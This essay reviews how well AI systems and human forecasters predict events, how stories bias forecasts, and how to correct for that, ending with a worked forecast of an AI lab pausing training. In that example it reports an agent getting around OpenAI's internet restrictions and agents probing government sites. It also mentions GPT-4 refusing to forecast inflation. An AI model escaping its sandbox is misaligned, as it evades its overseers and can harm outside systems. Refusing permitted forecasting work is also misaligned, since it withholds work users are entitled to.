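ForecastBench is the main contest between AI systems and human superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, several systems are statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The p-value for the difference is 0.41 for the leading system, made by Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi AI's system also ranks above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. These questions often require judgment about one-off events.

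Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objected in *Not So Fast*, pointing out that the human scores come from a single round in 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. It also notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its instructions, so the model may have done little more than copy them.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested how much forecasters add to those prices. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had received, and none did clearly better after correcting for the number of tests. On ForecastBench's index, where always answering 50% scores 50, the organizers' own simple models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. The superforecasters, who also saw the prices, scored 75.6, and Cassi's system scored 76.6.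 A system that relies on market prices will also pick up any taste for drama among the traders who set them.

Contests with fresh human forecasts also show that the best AI systems are now about as good as the best people on ordinary short-range questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters from the website Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. The p-value was 0.935, so the result gives almost no evidence of a real difference. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20 points. De Neufville (2026) notes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer cup that August, including first. He works with one of the competing companies, but the leaderboard is public.

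AI systems seem to be weaker on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won an election. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at these questions. Experts he spoke to expect gradual improvement and think the systems still trail top superforecasters. The institute is now testing AI on *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

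Models may also have trouble with chains of events. *ForecastBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the contest, found that models did much worse on questions combining several events. With these included, the best model, GPT-4o, had a Brier score of 0.130, against 0.076 for superforecasters. The researchers hadn't asked people the combined questions, so they calculated the human answers by assuming that the events were independent. GPT-4o is now far behind the best models, so this result may no longer hold.

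AI forecasters have also underestimated AI. Alexander says that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and it did. A system with a strong taste for dramatic outcomes would presumably have given a higher probability, but this is only one question.

### Asking for a story instead of a number

Two experiments compared asking a model for a forecast with asking it to write a story in which the outcome is already known. In mid-2023, Pham and Cunningham tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021, on events in 2022 (*ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, 2024). They asked the models either for a direct prediction or for a scene set after the event, such as the Oscars ceremony or a speech by Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve. They submitted each request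 100 times.

The stories helped GPT-4 forecast the Oscars, though it failed to predict Best Picture. It named Will Smith as Best Actor in all 100 stories and Jessica Chastain as Best Actress in 42, while direct requests often did worse than random guessing. But the 100 stories naming Will Smith count as only one correct forecast, repeated 100 times, and a handful of Oscars is too few to show that stories improve forecasts in general.

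For the economic questions, GPT-4 refused direct requests to predict inflation and unemployment, so there were no direct forecasts to compare with the stories. Fiction may only have got around the refusal, and Pham and Cunningham themselves suspect that OpenAI had discouraged the model from making predictions. The details of the story also mattered in odd ways. Speeches invented for Powell gave inflation figures close to what consumers expected at the time, but an anonymous professor's lectures were rarely accurate. Telling the model that Russia had invaded Ukraine made Powell's figures worse, although the invasion was real and relevant.

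Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, ran a larger test with 12 models and 464 Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024. Both kinds of request came with the same news summaries. The direct request told the model to act as a superforecaster, consider what could move the forecast up or down, and give a range before settling on a probability. The story request asked for a script, set on the day the question resolved, in which the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss the outcome. These are some of the Brier scores, where lower is better:

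| Model | Direct request | Story request |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.135 | 0.199 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 | 0.184 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.181 | 0.235 |
| GPT-4o | 0.188 | 0.194 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.192 | 0.187 |

Most models did worse with the story. Qwen3-235B did slightly better, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. All these models are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on current ones.

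The results don't show that models favor outcomes that make good stories. Lu had to insist that the two characters never get things wrong, because otherwise some scripts had them sighing over a failed prediction. That instruction may have made the forecasts too confident. If an event has a 70% chance, forecasting 95% instead of 70% worsens the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.2725. The story request may also have done worse because it left out the useful steps in the direct one. To separate these explanations from a preference for good stories, a researcher could give the models equally likely outcomes, some dramatic and some dull, and see whether the stories favored the dramatic ones.

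Most changes of wording make little difference. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, compared 37 sets of instructions with a plain request, using four models from 2024 and 100 ForecastBench questions. These are some of the changes in Brier score, where a negative number is an improvement:

| Added instruction | Change in score |
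|---|---|
| Reason in terms of frequencies | −0.014 |
| Start from the base rate | −0.011 |
| Analyze hypothetical scenarios | −0.007 |
| Beware of overconfidence | 0.000 |
| Simulate a dialogue | +0.009 |
| Reason with Bayes's rule | +0.030 |

None of the instructions improved forecasts by a statistically significant amount after correction for the number of comparisons. The two closest to storytelling, on scenarios and dialogue, had small effects in opposite directions. The instruction to reason with Bayes's rule clearly made forecasts worse. The average forecast was 19.9 points away from 50% with that instruction, compared with 13.4 for the plain request, so the models probably became more confident without becoming better informed.

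### Do models favor whatever the question names?

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tested 16 newer models on 60 everyday situations, such as a student preparing for an exam. They asked each model for the probability of success and, separately, for the probability of failure. Their measure of bias, which they call skew, is

P(success) + P(failure) − 100

with both probabilities in percent. Fourteen models had a positive skew, which Cho and Koshiyama call optimism. The exceptions were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at −5.1, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, at −7.7.

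A positive skew means that the model gives too much probability to whichever outcome the question names, so "optimism" is a misleading name for it. A model that gives 70% to success and 30% to failure when the two are equally likely is too optimistic, but its skew is zero. Friedman found a positive skew in NATO officials too, whose answers to opposite statements added up to 110%. GPT-5.4 had a skew of 10, so its answers also added up to 110%. In an initial set of runs, its average estimate was even slightly higher for failure than for success.

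The bias disappeared when a question stated the base rate, because the models just repeated the figure. But questions about unprecedented disasters don't include a base rate.

Cho and Koshiyama also warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to be too optimistic. Its average estimate fell by 3.6 points, which they count as about a third of the skew. The fraction could be 72%, because the skew is calculated by adding two estimates together and both may have fallen by 3.6 points. Either way, some of the bias remained, and they tried the warning on only one model.

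They found much less evidence of the conjunction fallacy. Three of the five models they tested never rated two events together as more probable than one of them alone, and the other two did so on 5% and 10% of the items. Among Tversky and Kahneman's students, 85% made this error about Linda. The models were surely trained on text about Linda, though, and may avoid this error while still overrating a scenario whose details fit together.

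The same models did worse when evidence arrived in several steps. Each piece of evidence should have moved the estimate in a known direction, but in the English tests, 28–33% of the changes went the wrong way. This result may matter more for long scenarios than the conjunction result, because a forecaster has to keep adjusting as the situation develops.

Another test added a single sentence, such as a mention that a founder had ten years of experience in the industry. GPT-5.4's estimates were 20.5 points higher with a favorable sentence than with an unfavorable one, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's were 25.8 points higher. Cho and Koshiyama call this susceptibility to narrative, but experience is also evidence that a founder will succeed. An irrelevant detail, like Jon's Stanford T-shirt, would be a better test.

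Older models gave mixed results on classic bias questions. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) found that larger and newer models answered questions about beliefs more rationally, but questions about preferences, such as choices between gambles, less rationally and more as people do. Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten questions about beliefs right, while the earlier Gemini 1.0 Pro got only two. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of the six questions about preferences, while the older Claude 2 gave it to only one. Telling models to think like a rational investor helped modestly. None of these experiments tested whether models expect ironic, deserved or dramatic endings.

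### What models learn from stories

AI systems that make forecasts might share these biases because language models first learn to predict the next word in text that people have written. Suppose that humans win in 90% of stories about a machine uprising. A model that completes such stories accurately will have the humans win 90% of the time, whatever would happen in a real uprising. This is reasonable for a system that predicts text, but treating the completion as a forecast introduces good-story bias.

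The risk that fiction will bias a model's forecasts is greater for the distant future, because its training data contains no news reports from 2050. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests, on weak evidence, that GPT-3.5 treated text about the future as fiction. The model often wrote from the standpoint of the present even when instructed otherwise. If later models behave similarly, they could rely on novels when forecasting 2050, even if they rely on news when forecasting next month.

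Later training can change these biases. Cho and Koshiyama compared models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. This training raised the skew by 15 to 41 points in all four pairs of Meta's Llama models and lowered it by 6 to 16 points in all five pairs of Alibaba's Qwen models. A chatbot's biases therefore don't come only from the human text it learned from.

Training on questions with known answers should work against good-story bias more directly. If developers reward a model for a low Brier score, inflating the probabilities of dramatic outcomes lowers its reward. If it gives 35% to events that happen 20% of the time, it would take about 110 questions to distinguish the resulting loss from bad luck. Few people ever answer that many questions about dramatic events, but a model can train on thousands.

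Training on resolved questions works only for the kinds of events those questions cover. Suppose the training set contains 2,000 questions about dramatic events within three months, and 97% resolve "no". The model may learn that stories mislead, or only that dramatic things rarely happen within three months. Training rewards both lessons equally, but the second could make the model underestimate the chance of dramatic events over 25 years. We can't tell from the model's accuracy on short-term questions which lesson it learned.

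### Asking AI about an AI catastrophe

Tetlock is part of the Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), a project that uses AI systems to forecast disasters caused by AI. Its questions cover disasters ranging from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of 10% of the world's population. Harford reports that the AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%.

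The two limits for AI are close to the median AI expert's estimates in the 2022 tournament. But an AI system can find those estimates online, and if it starts from them, its agreement with them is little evidence that they are right.

Nobody knows how accurate AIRO's forecasts are, because no question about a disaster on this scale has ever resolved "yes". If no such disaster happens by 2030, a forecast of 0.5% will get a Brier score of 0.000025 and a forecast of 5% will get 0.0025. Both are excellent scores, although one forecast is ten times the other. The record on short-term questions is not much help either, because a forecast for 2050 depends on conditional questions and on the pace of AI progress, and AI forecasters have done less well on both.

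Forecasts of smaller disasters can be checked sooner. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Comparing AIRO's forecasts of smaller losses with what happens should show whether its systems overestimate or underestimate the risk of accidents of that size.

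We would learn less from that about the largest disasters. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to the smaller kind of event and 5% to AI killing a billion people, both by 2050. AI killing a billion people would also count as an event of the first kind, so once a smaller disaster has happened, her estimate for the larger one should rise only to 5/70, or about 7%.

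## Which methods reduce the pull of a story on a forecast?

The simplest way to try to reduce a systematic error in judgment is to warn people about it, but warnings have a mixed record. Readers who were told that fiction contains errors still picked up false facts from short stories, while two minutes of reading about overconfidence improved the scores of Friedman's NATO officials. The officials could easily correct for overconfidence by moving every answer towards 50%. But someone who hears that stories distort forecasts still doesn't know which of her estimates a story has changed, or by how much.

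Giving people a specific procedure can work better than asking them to be fair. In 1984 the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston had supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two studies that reached opposite conclusions. People usually accept the study they like, find fault with the other, and end up more convinced than before. Asking them to be as fair as possible made no difference, but asking whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had found the opposite largely removed the effect.

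A warning can also make people overcorrect. Mellers and Horowitz, in *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions*, describe how intelligence analysts react to criticism. Analysts accused of missing a threat, as after the September 11 attacks, become readier to report one, while those accused of seeing a threat that wasn't there, as with Iraq's weapons, become readier to dismiss the next one. Mellers and Horowitz think analysts can't improve by reacting to criticism unless someone measures the accuracy of their predictions. A forecaster whose friends tease her for believing a film plot could overcorrect in the same way.

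### Starting from similar cases

*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* attributes many bad forecasts to people's tendency to treat each problem as unique. Starting from a reference class counters this tendency. In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman gives the example of guessing a woman's height. You start from the average for women in her city, then raise your guess when you learn that her son is the starting center of his school basketball team.

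Planners of large projects have adopted reference class forecasting. Collins reports in *The outside view* that a database of past projects informed decisions about Edinburgh's tram and London's Crossrail. According to *From Nobel Prize to project management*, the American Planning Association recommended the method in 2005. Collins also reports that planners typically overestimate demand for rail projects by 51%, but that figure measures their error without the method, so we can't infer from it how much the method helps.

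More direct evidence comes from the fourth year of the Good Judgment Project, when trained forecasters ticked which of ten principles they had used in each explanation. Only one principle, comparing the case with similar ones, was clearly linked to better accuracy. This doesn't prove that comparing cases improved accuracy, since careful forecasters may make more comparisons.

A sensible base rate can still lead to a bad score. In September 2011 the project asked whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would turn deadly by the end of the year. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that the best forecasters began at roughly 20%, the base rate for four months, and lowered their estimates as time passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained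 teams did worse on this question than untrained people working alone. But an event with a 20% chance should happen one time in five, so this isn't a reason to abandon base rates.

### Arguing for the other outcome

Koehler's review suggests that temporarily assuming an outcome makes people more confident in it, so an obvious remedy is to temporarily assume the opposite. In 1980 Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff had people answer general knowledge questions and state how confident they were. Writing down a reason their answer might be wrong brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy, but writing down a supporting reason didn't help, perhaps because they had already thought of one.

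Someone who has just read about an AI takeover could try to reduce the story's pull on her forecast by imagining that it is 2040 and explaining why no takeover has happened. The exercise fails if she gives only weak reasons. It can also fail if she imagines one specific alternative, such as a collapse of the AI industry, because she may then give too much probability to both stories and too little to everything else. Imagining only that no takeover has happened by 2040 is safer because it covers every alternative.

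### Training and practice

The Good Judgment Project's randomly assigned training in probability took about 45 minutes. Besides using reference classes, people learned to average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. These are some average Brier scores from the first year, by when people made their forecasts:

| Group | Question's first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
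| Alone, no training | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone, scenario training | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Team, no training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Team, probability training | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Mellers and colleagues use a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2, so for yes-or-no questions these figures are double the ones used earlier. Lower scores are still better. Probability training improved the accuracy of people working alone by 6% to 12% in each of the project's four years, which is a good result for 45 minutes of instruction.

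Probability training did slightly better than scenario training across all first-year groups. But among people who worked alone and answered more than 30 questions, both types of training improved scores by about the same amount. The scenario training included warnings against the errors that scenarios cause. The trial measured overall accuracy, so we don't know how much of the benefit came from resisting stories.

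Practice alone did little to improve accuracy, since forecasters who returned for another year were no more accurate than newcomers. Accuracy was more closely linked to how often people revised each forecast. Superforecasters averaged 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.4 for ordinary participants working alone. However, people chose how often to revise, so talented forecasters may have revised more simply because they were keener.

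Scoring forecasts reveals mistakes that forecasters wouldn't otherwise notice. When people in the tournament said they were 100% certain early in a question's life, they were right only about 70% of the time. Forecasters can get this kind of feedback on their predictions about AI test scores or product releases, but not about AI catastrophes. The tournament's questions also stayed open for only 102 days on average.

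### Combining forecasts

The Good Judgment Project's best method of combining forecasts averaged the odds instead of the probabilities. It multiplied the n forecasters' odds together, took the nth root, and raised the result to a power a:

combined odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(a/n)

Suppose three people give forecasts of 10%, 20% and 40%. The combined forecast is 21% with a = 1 and 12% with a = 1.5. A power above 1 moves the forecast further from 50%, which makes sense if each person is cautious because she has only part of the evidence.

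The full method also gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that it beat the simple average of a control group's forecasts by as much as 60%. Some of that gain may come from better forecasters rather than a better way of combining their forecasts.

The method can also make a shared bias worse. Suppose the evidence for some AI development justifies 45%, but everyone has read the same gripping scenario and says 60%. With a = 1.5, the method raises that to 65%. It would also lower a unanimous 5% forecast of extinction to 1.2%. The project chose its exponent by checking forecasts against outcomes, which nobody can do for extinction.

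Teams in the tournament did better than people working alone in all four years, apparently because their members shared information and discussed their reasons. But discussion can also spread one person's favorite story. A group forecasting AI could reduce that risk and keep the benefits of discussion by having everyone write down a probability before reading a scenario, then discuss it and forecast again.

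### Imagining several futures

Scenario planners try to reduce the pull of one story by adding others. *Polyscene* (2026) explains that workshops often pick the two most uncertain influences on the future and combine them to make four scenarios. It says the evidence is mixed on whether this counters biases.

Early experiments on scenarios had conflicting results. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker found that business students gave wider ranges for quantities such as profit margins after working with scenarios, which suggests that they had become less confident. In 1996 Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek ran an experiment with a control group, which Schoemaker's lacked, and found that psychology students became more confident in 50-year forecasts after reading scenarios.

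*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) tested scenario planning with transport experts at an American port. The experts judged 15 possible investments for the next 30 years three times, first before the exercise, then after spending a morning on one randomly assigned scenario, and again after hearing about all the scenarios.

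A morning with one randomly chosen scenario shifted the experts' advice toward investments that would be useful in that scenario. When the scenario made an investment useful, 63% of the judgments that changed became more favorable, compared with 47% of all changed judgments. When it made an investment wasteful, 69% became less favorable, compared with 53% overall. After the experts had heard about all the scenarios, their average confidence was 0.814, almost the same as at the start (0.811). The workshop had no control group, and the experts judged investments, not the probability of each scenario.

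Considering several futures had more effect on people's plans than on their confidence. In another workshop, the share of recommendations for the least flexible way of investing fell from 65% to 50%. People planning for AI could benefit in the same way without deciding how likely each scenario is.

Schoemaker suggests that scenarios work by using one bias to counter another. Detailed futures seem more likely than they should, which helps people who were too sure of a single outcome. The same effect harms people who weren't overconfident, like the experts in Tetlock's Canadian exercise. *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, a text for CIA analysts, also warns that building a detailed scenario makes the event seem more probable.

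A set of scenarios also doesn't show the full range of what could happen. *The Scenario Culture* (2019) points out that designing a set that includes every possibility is often difficult. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) describe five futures built from nine yes-or-no factors, such as whether AI automates its own research. Nine such factors have 512 combinations. The Centre for Future Generations, where they work, says it rejected some combinations as implausible and others as less relevant to policy. For example, it left out the combination of powerful open models and no large-scale misuse, but "not because it is unlikely". It also chose not to give the scenarios probabilities.

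These are reasonable choices for a planning exercise, but readers can easily mistake the result for a forecast. In the press release *‘Business-as-usual’ AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis*, the Centre for Future Generations points out that AI transforms society in every scenario it examined. That can't show that other futures are impossible, because the scenarios were chosen partly for their usefulness. The Centre also argues that existing AI is powerful enough to cause major change. That may be right, but the scenarios add no evidence for it.

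*AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK Government Office for Science, leaves out new policies so that officials can test their own ideas against each future. Someone who took the scenarios as predictions would be assuming that governments introduce no new policies in response to AI.

### What is AI similar to?

Reference classes are the most useful protection against stories in ordinary forecasting, but it is hard to find a good one for AI catastrophe. People compare AI with past technologies, with failed prophecies of doom, or with the arrival of a more capable species. A standard formula for small samples, Laplace's rule, shows how much the choice matters:

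estimate = (times it happened + 1) / (number of cases + 2)

Suppose, with invented counts, that none of 20 major technologies wiped out humanity, none of 200 prophecies of the end of the world came true, and a more capable species wiped out 7 of the 10 rivals it met. The formula gives 4.5%, 0.5% and 67%, which average 24%. Anyone who dislikes that figure can change it by adding another reference class.

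Each comparison also assumes part of the answer. Comparing AI with past technologies treats it as a tool that stays under human control. A list of failed prophecies measures how reliable prophets are, not anything about AI. Comparing AI with species assumes it will pursue its own interests at our expense. All three have familiar plots: people master a new invention, another crank turns out to be wrong, or a newcomer replaces the old inhabitants. A forecaster who picks the class whose plot seems to fit AI is still relying on a story, even though her estimate now looks like a statistic.

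According to *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, American leaders deciding whether to send troops to Vietnam relied heavily on two cases that came easily to mind, the failure of appeasement before the Second World War and the successful intervention in Korea. Both seemed comparable to Vietnam and supported sending troops.

A forecaster can reduce a story's pull somewhat by writing down why a reference class is relevant before looking up its base rate. She can also report the full range of estimates from several classes. Asking a narrower question, such as how often companies stop using a product after it causes an accident, often helps because narrower questions have better reference classes. Answering them doesn't settle how likely a catastrophe is, though.

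### Will a leading lab stop training for a month?

A forecaster could use these methods together to answer the question "Will a leading AI lab pause frontier training for at least a month in 2027?" Frontier training means training the most capable new models.

The forecaster starts by writing down the story that comes to mind. Perhaps an AI agent escapes during a test, the company's founder faces an angry Senate, and he halts all training weeks before his biggest launch. A rival that kept training then overtakes his company. She may then feel that a probability of 40% is about right. But the escape, the hearing and the rival aren't part of the question, so she crosses them out.

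She then has to define the bare event, which can be hard, as OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller runs continued. If delaying one run counts as a pause, a month-long pause may already have happened.

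On September 20, an agent got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it stopped that run and "subsequently" paused all other training of its most capable models. The wider pause was to last until the company had confirmed the gap was closed and done more security tests. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided to halt development hours after a disclosure on September 25. The length of the pause therefore depends on whether one counts from the first stopped run or from the wider halt several days later.

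The forecaster decides that the answer is "yes" if OpenAI, Anthropic or Google confirms that it did no training on its most capable models for 30 consecutive days in 2027, whatever the reason. She then lists dull ways this could or couldn't happen:

- **Yes:** moving the work to more secure computers takes five weeks instead of two, a fire damages a data center, or a court orders a halt during a lawsuit.
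- **No:** engineers fix the problem in ten days, the company pauses only one kind of training, or a pause begins in mid-December and runs into 2028.

Another dull possibility is that a company sees no reason to stop. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic said in August 2026 that it didn't need to slow down.

For her reference class, she takes OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 and counts neither as a month-long stop to all frontier training. Condon reports that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again, so she assumes two more pauses in 2027. If each has a 5% chance of lasting a month, the chance that at least one does is

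1 − 0.95² ≈ 10%

The 5% is the weakest part of this estimate. With no long pauses in two cases, Laplace's rule gives a 25% chance that each new pause will be long, or a 44% chance that at least one of two will be. She needs other reasons to justify 5%, such as the cost of leaving expensive computers idle while rivals keep training. Another careful forecaster could start much higher.

Suppose that in January 2027 one of these companies promises not to resume training after a serious incident until outside inspectors approve. The forecaster thinks such a promise is three times as likely in a year with a month-long pause as in a year without one. Her odds of a pause rise from 1:9 to 3:9, or from 10% to 25%. She already used OpenAI's 2026 pauses to get the 10%, so she shouldn't raise her estimate for them again.

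Doing this calculation on paper helps. *Theorem for Prediction* describes an experiment in which people read a series of events and rated how strongly each one pointed to war rather than peace. Their final estimates were much more cautious than their ratings implied. People can underreact to evidence, as they did here, as well as overreact to a story.

Finally, she checks that her answers add up:

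| What happens in 2027 | Probability |
|---|---|
| A pause of at least 30 days | 25% |
| Only shorter pauses | 60% |
| No pause | 15% |

Her original story is only one way to get a month-long pause, so its probability must be below 25%. If it still feels like 40%, she is committing the conjunction fallacy. The next day she can ask herself how likely 2027 is to pass *without* a month-long pause. If she says 80% instead of 75%, the wording has affected her answer.

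She also has to lower the estimate as time passes. A 30-day pause has to start by December 2 to fit into 2027. If she gives 25% on February 1 and no pause has started by July 1, half of the ten months in which one could begin have gone. If the risk is the same every month and she has learned nothing else, her estimate should fall to

1 − √0.75 ≈ 13%

### When nobody can score the forecast

The question about a pause will have an answer by the beginning of 2028, but if a forecast of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to score it. We therefore can't test whether scored practice or weighting people by their past accuracy improves forecasts of extinction itself. A forecaster can still compare reference classes, argue for the opposite outcome and check that her probabilities add up.

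She can also forecast nearer events, called indicators, that might make extinction more likely. If I is such an indicator and E is extinction, then

P(E) = P(I) × P(E | I) + P(not I) × P(E | not I)

Suppose two forecasters each give a 20% chance that AI agents will survive outside their developers' control for a month by 2030. If that happens, one puts the chance of extinction at 10% and the other at 0.1%. If both think extinction is impossible otherwise, their overall estimates are 2% and 0.02%. They will get the same score on the indicator whatever happens, even though one estimate of extinction is a hundred times the other.

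Indicators can show whether a forecaster understands how fast AI is improving, how often agents exceed their instructions, or how companies respond to accidents, but not whether she is right about what would happen after people lost control of AI. Success on other long-range questions may not carry over to this one either. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) studied national borders and nuclear weapons because these change slowly and have known causes, which gave forecasters "a sporting chance".

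Even experts find it hard to judge how one event would change the chance of another. Lanir and Kahneman (2006), in *An Experiment in Decision Analysis in Israel in 1975*, describe asking 19 people, including intelligence analysts and academics, what would follow if peace negotiations between Israel and Egypt failed. The experts thought failure would make war more likely but wouldn't affect the chance of regime change in Jordan or Saudi Arabia, although a war would obviously have threatened both governments. Three decades later, Lanir and Kahneman concluded that the experts had answered the easier question of whether failure would directly cause each event.

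Forecasters could make the same mistake about AI. Someone estimating how a month-long pause would affect the chance of a catastrophe may think about the extra safety work and forget that a less careful rival could take the lead.

Lanir and Kahneman still think that repeated estimates are useful, because changes in them can be informative even when the numbers are unreliable. A forecaster could record her estimate of the probability of extinction every few months, along with her reasons for any change. If the estimate jumps after she watches a film and she can't name any new evidence, she should return it to its previous value.
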